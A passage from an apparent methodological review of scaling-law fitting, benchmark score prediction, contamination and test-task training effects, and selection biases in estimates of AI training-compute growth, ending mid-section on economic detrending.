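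A more basic problem is that Czech and colleagues calculated the waste against an Approach 3 fit to the unfiltered data. A fall in the waste therefore means only that Approach 2 on filtered data agrees better with Approach 3 on unfiltered data, and both could be wrong.

The benchmark for the Chinchilla runs is doubtful. In an appendix, Czech and colleagues give the constants of an Approach 3 fit to the 217 runs that used less than 10^21 FLOP. Their β is 0.459, close to the 0.452 that Besiroglu and colleagues got with the five outliers included, so the outliers are probably still in the data. At Chinchilla's budget, these constants imply that the optimal model has 125 billion parameters and is trained on 770 billion tokens, or about 6 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the real Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, wasted about 12% of its compute.

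That is almost exactly the 12.5% waste that remained after filtering. The filtered parabolas may have ended up near the familiar 20 tokens per parameter, in which case much of that waste would be an error in the benchmark. The percentage alone isn't enough to confirm this, because a model that is too large can waste as much as one that is too small. Simulated runs with a known optimum would give a cleaner test. Czech and colleagues used such runs to compare fitting methods but tested the filters only on real data.

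### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the loss surface directly with variable projection, which searches over only α and β. Once these two are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are known for every run, so the loss formula is linear in E, A and B, and linear regression gives their best values without a search. The method solves for E, A and B at each point on a 32 × 32 grid of α and β values, then refines the best pair. With the same 1,024 starting points, a grid over all five unknowns would cover only four values of each.

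The smaller search is also less likely to stop too soon. Near the minimum of the full problem, changing A or B hardly affects the fitting error, so an optimizer may stop before finding the right values. Czech and colleagues measured this with the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the fitting error. In one example, it fell from 350 billion for the full search to 11 for the smaller one. Searches with the standard method still often stop before reaching the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran it from 3,125 starting points on four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, and the final fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

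Czech and colleagues tested each method on noisy simulated runs, fitting it 9,216 times to a very asymmetric surface with drifting ranges. The largest error in a was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for Approach 3 as Hoffmann and colleagues specified it, and 34% for variable projection. Typical errors were about the same for the last two, so the main advantage of variable projection over a careful Approach 3 fit is that it is simpler and harder to get wrong. The 716% figure probably exaggerates Approach 2's failures, because the noise was at or above the top of the range Czech and colleagues found in real runs. Approach 2 has no bias when the exponents are equal and the ranges are perfectly centred, but in a test of that case with realistic noise, the variance of its estimates was still about eight times that of the other two methods.

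Variable projection is sensitive to outliers because it minimises squared errors, which gives extreme runs a lot of influence. The simulated noise contained no outliers, and Czech and colleagues usually removed outliers before fitting real data. Even a complete search doesn't rule out other laws that fit almost as well but extrapolate differently.

### Reducing the weight of outliers

The Huber loss is an alternative to deleting runs. Let z be the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the observed loss. The Huber loss is

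H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) otherwise.

The derivative of the Huber loss measures how strongly a run influences the fit. *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator* (2023) gives this derivative as the error z up to a threshold δ, and as δ beyond it. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, or about a 0.1% error in the loss. A run with a 10% error therefore influences the fit no more than one with a 0.1% error, whereas with squared errors it would have about a hundred times as much influence.

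*An Alternative Probabilistic Interpretation of the Huber Loss* (2019) examines how the right threshold depends on the noise in the data. A threshold of 0.001 is very low for the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. Neighbouring colours on the scale represent losses 0.36% apart, so reading the colours can by itself cause errors of up to 0.18%. Most runs are probably beyond the threshold, where each has the same influence on the fit, regardless of the size of its error.

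Besiroglu and colleagues used the Huber loss with and without the five outliers, and β still moved from 0.366 to 0.452. The Huber loss limits the influence of large errors but not leverage, which is the influence a run has because its combination of model size and token count is unusual. On their refitted surface, at 10^19 FLOP, the data term B/D^β makes up 35% of the loss at 0.4 tokens per parameter and 19% at 20 tokens per parameter. A change in β therefore shifts the predictions for the outliers nearly twice as much as it shifts those for runs at 20 tokens per parameter. Few other runs have such low ratios of tokens to parameters, so there is little data to offset the outliers' effect on the fit.

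In the appendix by Czech and colleagues, replacing squared errors with a Huber loss on the 217 runs lowered β from 0.459 to 0.408 and a from 0.567 to 0.557. At Chinchilla's budget, this raised the best ratio only from about 6 to 7 tokens per parameter, whereas deleting the five outliers in the refits by Besiroglu and colleagues raised it from 6 to 18. A robust loss is a sensible default against scattered errors, but researchers still have to decide what to do with a group of runs that the formula doesn't describe.

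Tests on held-out runs also suggest that the benefit of a Huber loss is modest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and predicted runs with up to 1,024 times more compute. On held-out IsoFLOP runs, the average error was 9.0 × 10^−5 with a Huber loss and 10.6 × 10^−5 with squared errors. On a second set of runs, it was 9.8 × 10^−5 and 9.9 × 10^−5. The comparison is biased towards the Huber fit because the errors were measured with a Huber loss. The two fits also used different optimizers.

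The choice of runs made at least as much difference in that study. When the fit also included runs with other combinations of batch size and number of training steps, the error on the held-out IsoFLOP runs rose from 9.0 to 11.8. The Chinchilla formula depends only on model size and the total number of tokens, so it cannot account for those differences.

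## Chance correction, task selection and contamination in benchmark scaling

Scaling laws mostly predict loss, but developers and forecasters usually want to know how a model will do on a benchmark, a scored set of questions or tasks. Analysts tend to pre-process benchmark scores more than losses. They subtract the score that guessing would earn, leave out tasks with erratic results, and try to adjust for training that prepared some models for the test.

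### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced each step in calculating multiple-choice scores for five families of language models and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

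For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each scoring step followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of the questions passed that level. Marking the answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

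The probabilities of the wrong options cause the drop. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It gets the question right if the three wrong options have 0.2 each but wrong if one of them has 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, an analyst would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option, which can vary by several orders of magnitude between questions where the correct answer has the same probability.

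A right-or-wrong mark on a single question contains little information, so a weaker correlation at the last step is partly unavoidable. The fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence because it happens while the measure is still continuous. Averaging over many questions smooths scores, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is competing with the correct answer, so the effects don't naturally tend to cancel.

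### Correcting for chance

Guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test, so small models score around 25% however little they know. The usual correction is

s′ = (s − r)/(1 − r),

where s is the score and r is the chance level. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a comparison of multilingual training datasets, uses this formula to put tasks with different numbers of options on one scale. For a single task, the correction only stretches the scale, and a straight line stays straight. It matters much more when the analyst then takes logits.

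Suppose one model scores 28% and another, trained with ten times more compute, scores 40%. The corrected scores are 4% and 20%.

| | Logit at 28% | Logit at 40% | Difference | Predicted score after another tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.94 | −0.41 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Corrected scores | −3.18 | −1.39 | 1.79 | 70% |

Correcting for chance makes the slope 3.3 times as steep. For a raw score s and a guessing rate r, the corrected logit is ln((s − r)/(1 − s)). A small change in s moves the corrected logit further than the raw logit, by a factor of s(1 − r)/(s − r). On a four-option test, this factor is 7 at a score of 28%, 2 at 40% and 1.04 at 90%. Two studies of the same benchmark can therefore report different rates of early progress but similar rates of late progress just because only one corrected for chance.

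The corrected slope is usually better because the raw logit uses a floor of 0%, and weak models don't score that low on a multiple-choice test. But the correction magnifies noise. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 28% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which has seven times as much effect on the corrected logit as on the raw one. The chance level also has to be accurate. If the true floor were 26%, the difference in the table would be 2.13 instead of 1.79. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) estimated the floor by averaging the scores of ten very small models, which is safer than assuming that models choose evenly among the options.

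A score at or below chance has no corrected logit, so many analysts would drop it, which is selection on the outcome. Consider models whose true score is 26% on a 200-question test where chance is 25%. About 40% of them will score 25% or less through bad luck and be dropped. The rest will average 28%, with an average corrected logit of −3.4 instead of the true −4.3. This makes the weakest models look better than they are, which flattens the slope. Correcting for chance steepens the slope, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

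Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models and described the corrected score Q′ with the formula −ln Q′ = A/C^α, where C is training compute. They used a stricter filter, fitting the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were noisier. This filter would drop the 28% model in the table. Their fits still predicted held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute reasonably well. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The filter therefore probably did little harm over that range of compute. Filtering by a minimum level of compute would be safer, because it selects runs by the predictor instead of the score.

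Analysts can also avoid dropping low scores by putting the chance level in the formula and fitting the raw scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, used

score = g + (1 − g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c),

and estimated the chance level g together with the other constants. When they removed g, their error in predicting a model with 70 billion parameters rose from 0.5 to 11.7 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 1.4 to 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It also rose from 0.8 to 3.2 points on MATH, where models write out their answers and guessing hardly helps. The extra constant therefore seems to improve the fit partly by making the curve more flexible.

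### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the average error over many tasks for two training runs, using experiments that needed 20 times less compute. Their formula relates this average error to the model's loss on a fixed sample of text, the validation data.

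Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 individual tasks in that study. Only 18, or 39%, closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss or score. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to judge, or stayed flat before suddenly improving. The two studies are compatible, since an average over dozens of tasks can improve smoothly even when most of the individual tasks don't.

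The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and fairly small models, so it shouldn't be read as a general success rate. Some of the flat tasks may simply have been too hard for models of that size. More worrying is how easily the trends changed when Lourie and colleagues altered details that most researchers would consider harmless:

- On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when web text served as validation data. With computer code as validation data, one collection looked much better.
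- On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.
- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in another team's data. The two teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's data showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

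The validation data can also change a scaling law for loss alone. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models for *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* and found that all five constants of the loss surface depended on the choice of validation set.

Krajewski and colleagues dispute the conclusion that benchmark scaling is unreliable. They predict scores directly from compute, so they don't have to choose validation data, and they keep the training recipe and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. This is a good way to plan a company's next model, but it doesn't cover comparisons between models from different developers. Their success rate also depends on which tasks they count. They trained a second set of models on web text alone, and these scored near chance on code and maths. The team then fitted only the eight of twelve tasks on which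 models beat chance by more than ten points.

### Keeping only the predictable tasks

Dropping erratic tasks changes what the fitted trend measures, from progress on the whole benchmark to progress on the predictable tasks. Suppose four of ten tasks gain 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, while the other six have so far gained nothing. Based on the four tasks alone, the forecast gain from the next tenfold increase is 10 points. This doesn't indicate how much the whole benchmark will gain, which is 4 points if the other six tasks stay flat and 22 if they suddenly gain 30 each.

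A good fit on selected tasks is weak evidence that benchmarks in general are predictable. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses only tasks on which scores rise steadily during training, vary little and exceed chance. This is sensible for comparing training datasets, because a task with random scores can't separate good data from bad. But these tasks are a poor test of whether benchmark scores generally rise steadily, because tasks without that pattern were excluded. A study that selects tasks this way should report how many it dropped and test its forecasts on models not used to select the tasks.

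In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) developed a signal-to-noise ratio for choosing tasks. Signal is the largest gap between the scores of any two models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score. Noise is how much a model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. On tasks with a higher ratio, small models tended to rank pairs of training datasets in the same order as larger models more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

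Heineman and colleagues reduced the MMLU exam from 57 subjects to the 16 with the highest signal-to-noise ratios. Dataset rankings based on small models' scores were then correct 2.6 percentage points more often than with the full exam. On another benchmark, keeping six subjects raised the rate by 5 points. The filter also seems to remove faulty material, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

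These gains are in choosing between datasets, and the "large" models had only about a billion parameters. They don't show that the selected subjects give a better estimate of growth. Selecting for a high ratio favours subjects on which models differ widely, and if those subjects also improve fastest with scale, they will overstate progress on the full exam.

Xu and colleagues also select predictable questions, but they then convert the forecast back to the full benchmark. They used eight models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, to predict the 70-billion-parameter model:

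1. They ran each small model 100 times on every question and recorded how often it was right.
2. They grouped questions whose success rates changed with model size in a similar way.
3. They fitted their formula to each group and kept the groups that were clearly improving and not heading for a low ceiling.
4. They predicted the large model's score on the remaining questions, then converted it to a score on the full benchmark using a smooth curve fitted to results from existing models.

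The average forecast error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 points, and the largest was 2.68. Four other methods had average errors between 3.1 and 5.3 points, and their largest errors ranged from 6 to 13. The forecast for the full BBH benchmark was off by 0.5 points, even though the selected questions made up only 53% of it.

The conversion in the last step assumes that performance on the selected questions will relate to performance on the rest in the same way for the new model as for existing ones. Xu and colleagues sometimes calibrated it with another developer's model of about the same size as their target, which makes the forecast less purely an extrapolation from small models. The method's advantage also shrank when they applied the groups to a model with a different architecture. The average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for a simple extrapolation, but the largest error was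 slightly worse, at 8.1 points compared with 7.9.

### Averaging checkpoints and changing the metric

Researchers can reduce noise without dropping any tasks. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Most studies use only the final checkpoint, so part of the difference between two models' scores depends on when training stopped.

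Heineman and colleagues averaged the last several checkpoints of each small model, fitted a scaling law to the averages and predicted the performance of a held-out model with 13 billion parameters. Averaging reduced the prediction error on 20 of 30 tasks. For the average of all 30, the error fell from 1.03% to 0.86%. It fell most for the average of six maths tasks, from 11.3% to 2.3%, but rose slightly on MMLU and one coding benchmark.

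Averaging checkpoint scores includes both high and low ones, so it doesn't select on the outcome. If a model is still improving when training ends, the average will be slightly below its final score. The gap shouldn't affect the slope much as long as it is similar for all models.

For these tests, Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Because this measure ignores the wrong options, it avoids the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Compared with the usual scores, it lowered the prediction error for the 13-billion-parameter model on 73% of benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the error fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. However, these two errors are percentages of different quantities, and a 1% error in bits per byte could mean a large or a small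 error in the number of problems solved.

Converting the forecast back to accuracy can introduce errors. Krajewski and colleagues tested methods that first predict the probability of the correct answer and then use it to predict accuracy. The average errors were 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 points when they predicted accuracy directly from compute.

### Training on the test task

A model's score also depends on how well its training prepared it for the test. If its training data included the test questions, which researchers call contamination, it may have memorised the answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies a milder practice, in which developers train models on the same kind of task without using the test questions. Some add question-and-answer data to the general training text, while others choose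 training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is accuracy, and c marks the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. Models that score at chance can stay in the fit because the formula includes r.

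Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same task-specific data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap almost disappeared.

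| Comparison at equal compute | Gap before equal fine-tuning (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without test preparation, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without test preparation, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
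| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The middle two rows show a test of the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained some copies of the older models on task-relevant data but not others, which produced performance gaps like those between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups in the same way then removed the gaps.

The last two rows suggest that newer models were better at the question format and hadn't just memorised answers. In the standard versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the question doesn't list the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. Newer and older models did about equally well on these versions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options, as MMLU does, newer models were more than 11 points ahead. Removing the list from MMLU reduced the gap there from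 about 7 points to less than 1.

Equal fine-tuning also reduced the estimate of recent progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best score available at each level of compute. After fine-tuning, this improvement was about one-sixth as large on MMLU and about one-fifth as large on GSM8K.

Among older models, training on 64,000 examples lowered the compute needed to rise above chance on MMLU from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. A straight-line fit of scores against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. With fewer models near chance, the chance correction and the treatment of very low scores matter much less.

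The raw 19-point advantage on GSM8K is real for someone choosing a model to use as released, but it is mostly a bias when estimating how much more capability general training now produces from the same compute. Even for that estimate, the adjusted gap may miss some progress. Many newer models are small and trained on far more data than the Chinchilla law recommends, which should lower their scores at a given compute. They match older models anyway, which suggests some improvement in training, and they are also much cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters performs about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion, and both needed similar training compute.

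### Adjusting by experiment or deleting data

Deleting the models suspected of test preparation would be simpler than fine-tuning every model, but it requires knowing which ones to delete. Developers often don't publish their training data, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that methods for detecting what data a model was trained on are only partly successful. An analyst might instead delete models that score suspiciously well for their compute, but that would be selection on the outcome and would also remove models that score well because of better training methods. Most of the deleted models would probably be recent, so the estimated trend would be too flat.

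Deleting contaminated questions works better when models have memorised particular answers. It doesn't help when training has made a model better at multiple-choice questions in general, because the advantage extends to every remaining question. A regression can't solve this problem without an experiment either, because the term θN measures the gap between newer and older models but can't separate test preparation from other improvements made over the same period.

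Equal fine-tuning keeps every model and every question. Its main drawbacks are that researchers need suitable training data for each task and permission to train each model, which rules out many commercial systems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a separate training set. It first trains each model on one benchmark question, then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the same questions used for the final evaluation. Models ranked quite differently on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, before this training, but the two rankings were much more similar afterwards. That would be expected if the method removed differences in preparation, but it doesn't show that the remaining differences in score are the right size for estimating a trend.

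## Which models count in the growth of training compute

Benchmark scores rise partly because developers use more compute to train their models. Epoch AI estimated that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. Forecasters therefore fit trends to training compute too, usually on a logarithmic scale. Published growth rates range from about 2x to more than 11x a year. Much of the difference comes from which models and years the analysts included.

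### The published growth rates

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave an early estimate of this growth. It included only models that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. An appendix lists important results that used little compute, which OpenAI left out of the fit. One is the original Transformer from 2017, the design behind today's language models. Training it took roughly 20,000 times less compute than training AlphaGo Zero, a system from the same year that plays the board game Go.

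Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They gave each model a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of its training compute and the average for models released around the same time. They dropped models more than 2 standard deviations below the average. Among models released from late 2015 onward, they put those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average into a separate large-scale group.

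Epoch AI has since extended this dataset. In 2024 it fitted one trend to all notable models with a compute estimate, and another to the running top ten, meaning models that were among the ten largest to date when released. Its latest estimate, in *Trends in AI*, uses a running top five and covers only language models.

| Analysis | Models included | Number | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
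|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well known, high compute for their time | 15 | 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models except low outliers | 98 | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 5.6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale group | 16 | Sept 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 333 | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Large-scale models by the z-score rule | Part of the 333 | 2010–May 2024 | 3.7x | 6.4 |
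| Epoch AI, 2024 | Running top ten | Part of the 333 | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Running top ten without two AlphaGo models | Part of the 333 | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI, latest | Running top five language models | Not given | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 |

Most of the analyses report only one of the last two columns, and the other can be calculated from it. Small differences in yearly growth compound, so over five years, growth of 3.7x a year means 690 times more compute, while 5.3x a year means 4,200 times more. Those two estimates use the same database and period, and differ only in how they select the large models.

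### Choosing models by their compute

In these trends, compute is the outcome and the release date is the predictor. Choosing models by their compute therefore selects on the outcome, which flattened the slope in the earlier example with a threshold on y. How much this distorts the slope depends on whether the threshold rises as the field's compute grows.

Keeping only models above a fixed compute threshold can understate growth, because it drops more of the smaller models in early years than in later ones. Suppose three models come out every year: a typical one, one ten times smaller and one ten times larger. The typical model uses 10^21 FLOP in the first year, 10^22 in the second and 10^23 in the third. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP keeps one model from the first year, two from the second and all three from the third. The fitted growth is then 3.2x a year, whereas keeping the largest model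 of each year gives the correct 10x. Epoch AI labels models as large-scale using a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which is fine for counting them but would be a poor basis for a growth rate.

The z-score threshold rises as training compute grows, so it avoids this problem, but it depends on every model in the database. If the logarithms of compute follow a normal distribution, about 22% of models pass it. That group includes only the largest models when the database has few from a given period, but extends well below the frontier when it has hundreds. This probably explains part of the gap between 3.7x and 5.3x.

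Epoch AI says it replaced the z-score with a running top ten because the ranking is less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and because it better matches what its researchers think of as frontier models. The lower sensitivity to low-compute models matters most, because the database is least complete for them. In its projections of model numbers, Epoch AI says the true total above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher than its count of notable models. Adding the missing models could change many z-scores but would hardly affect the top ten.

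Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye, then set a threshold that reproduced their selection. When they lowered the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, the doubling time of the group's training compute rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but this doesn't show that there are two separate groups. Some models would also have ended up far above the average if the spread of compute within a single group had widened over time. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

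Even the trend for all notable models uses a sample selected partly by compute. In 2024, a model could qualify as notable through citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or wide use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) lists a further criterion, a training cost above $1 million. Few models cost that much in the early 2010s, so this criterion mostly adds large recent models and probably makes the trend steeper. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the estimated growth in training compute for all notable models since 2010 had risen to 4.4x a year by September 2025, although newly released models could also explain the increase.

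### What a running top ten measures

A fit to all notable models estimates how fast the compute of a typical notable model grows. A fit to the running top ten estimates growth among the largest training runs, which is more useful for predicting the size of the next record run. Epoch's estimates of 4.1x per year for all notable models and 5.3x for the top ten can both be right. If they are, the largest runs moved ahead of typical ones by a further factor of about 40 over the 14 years covered. That is plausible, since Sevilla and colleagues found that some companies began training models about 100 times larger than the existing trend in late 2015.

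The size of the largest training runs also depends on how many models are released. In a normal distribution, the largest of 10 values is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.5 above it. If the number of models released each year rises, the largest runs will therefore grow faster than typical ones, even if the spread stays the same. This growth is real, but extrapolating it assumes that the number of models will keep rising.

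A running ranking can't show a decline, because a year with only small runs adds no points to the series. The start of the series can also be misleading, because unless the ranking includes earlier models, the first ten qualify however small they are.

Epoch's growth estimates for language models depend heavily on the start date. From June 2017 to May 2024, compute grew 9.5x a year for all notable language models and 10x for the running top ten. After mid-2020, the top ten grew only about 5x a year. According to Epoch, language models started well below the largest systems in other fields and grew unusually fast until they caught up. Another three years of growth at 9.5x a year would multiply compute by about 860, compared with 125 at 5x. Epoch's latest estimate starts in 2020, so it leaves out most of the catch-up period.

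### How a few extreme models tilt the line

In a least-squares fit, raising one model's log compute by e changes the slope by

(t − t̄)·e / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t is the model's release date and t̄ is the average date. An unusually large model makes the line steeper if it comes late in the period and flatter if it comes early. In the middle it has almost no effect on the slope.

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games of Go. They fall near the middle of Epoch's 2010 to 2024 period, so a single line fitted to the whole period gives growth of 5.3x a year with or without them. Epoch also fitted a line with a bend and found a slowdown around 2018. The two models are close to the bend, so including them raises the start of the later segment and makes it less steep, which reduces growth after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Epoch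 prefers the fit without them because they are unusual examples of modern machine learning. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to predict the training compute of language models, but the two models did use that much compute.

These Go systems also help explain why the older estimates disagree. OpenAI's data end with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which make the fitted line steeper. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute of the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

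Sevilla and colleagues split their own data at AlphaZero's release in December 2017. Compute doubled every 3.7 months before that date and every 4.5 months after it, but a single line fitted to the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either part. This is possible because compute drops about twentyfold between the two lines, from about 10^21 FLOP at the end of the first to about 5 × 10^19 at the start of the second. The large Go systems raise the end of the first line, and the later data contain many smaller models. The 3.7-month figure is close to OpenAI's 3.4, although it comes from 31 models instead of 15. OpenAI's fast growth estimate therefore seems to depend more on when its data end than on its inclusion rule.

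Very small samples make this problem worse. When Sevilla and colleagues used only the seven models that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months, so they advise against fitting trends to record-setters. Epoch estimated growth of 10.9x a year from OpenAI's five flagship GPT models but 5.3x from a broader set of OpenAI's largest models.

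### Epoch's robustness checks

Epoch AI repeated its frontier fit with every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 models, and growth stayed between 5.2x and 5.4x a year. In a separate analysis of growth since 2018, Epoch got 4.2x a year and found little change when it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models, or started in 2017 or 2019. The choice of cutoff therefore has little effect on either estimate. However, these samples overlap heavily, so their agreement is weak evidence against other errors.

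Epoch also checked whether its growth rates could predict later models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives about 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. The data behind the growth rate include GPT-4, so this isn't a real forecast. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates imply about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between them, but the choice between notable and frontier models would have changed a forecast less than three years ahead by a factor of almost nine.

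### Models without a compute estimate

All these analyses need a figure for each model's training compute. In 2018, OpenAI could confirm most of its estimates with the researchers who had trained the models. Developers now disclose much less. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 selected closed models, including every one released in 2026, while all 35 open-weight models had one. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The public data can't confirm or rule out that the largest run grew 5x over the following year, to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

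Whether a model's compute is missing depends on the developer and the date, and probably also on the amount of compute, so the gaps can bias the growth estimate. Random gaps across all years would only make it less precise. When the largest recent runs are missing, smaller ones take their places in the ranking and lower the end of the fitted line. Suppose the average compute of the top five models grows 5x a year for five years. If missing models halve the last year's measured average, the fitted growth falls to 4.4x a year. If they reduce that average to a tenth of its true value, the fitted growth falls to 3.2x a year. In a fit to all notable models, the bias could go the other way, because developers also release small closed models without disclosing their compute.

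Missing data can affect growth estimates even when some details of a model are known. Epoch's analysis of growth since 2018 estimated yearly growth in chip speed (1.41x), number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x). The product of these is 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x growth in compute. Epoch attributes the difference to missing values, since each estimate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.3x a year.

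### What imputation assumes

Imputation means filling in missing values with estimates. The most direct way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. OpenAI usually assumed a share of 33% and aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. To allow for such errors, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 when they calculated their intervals. This works if the errors in the estimates are independent across models, but not if they share an error, such as underestimating the training time of every recent closed model, which would change the slope of the fitted trend.

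If the number of chips is also secret, an analyst could give each missing model the compute that the fitted trend predicts for its release date. This assumes that the missing models follow the same trend as the known ones. The slope wouldn't change, but it would look more certain because the sample would seem larger. The analyst could instead estimate the missing values from open-weight models released in the same months, which assumes that open and closed developers train models of similar size. Costa warns that treating compute as missing at random makes a statistical assumption about developers' disclosure habits.

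An analyst could also infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This requires knowing how much compute a new model needs to reach a given score, and that amount falls over time as algorithms improve. If the analyst underestimates this improvement, the inferred compute will be too high and the growth trend too steep.

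## What economists learned from removing trends before fitting

Studies of training compute aim to measure a trend, but economists often remove trends from their data before fitting a model. They do this because output, consumption and the money supply all grow over the decades, so any two of them are correlated even if neither affects the other.

### When detrending gives the right answer

Suppose a variable y depends on x and also drifts over time:

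y = βx + γt + e

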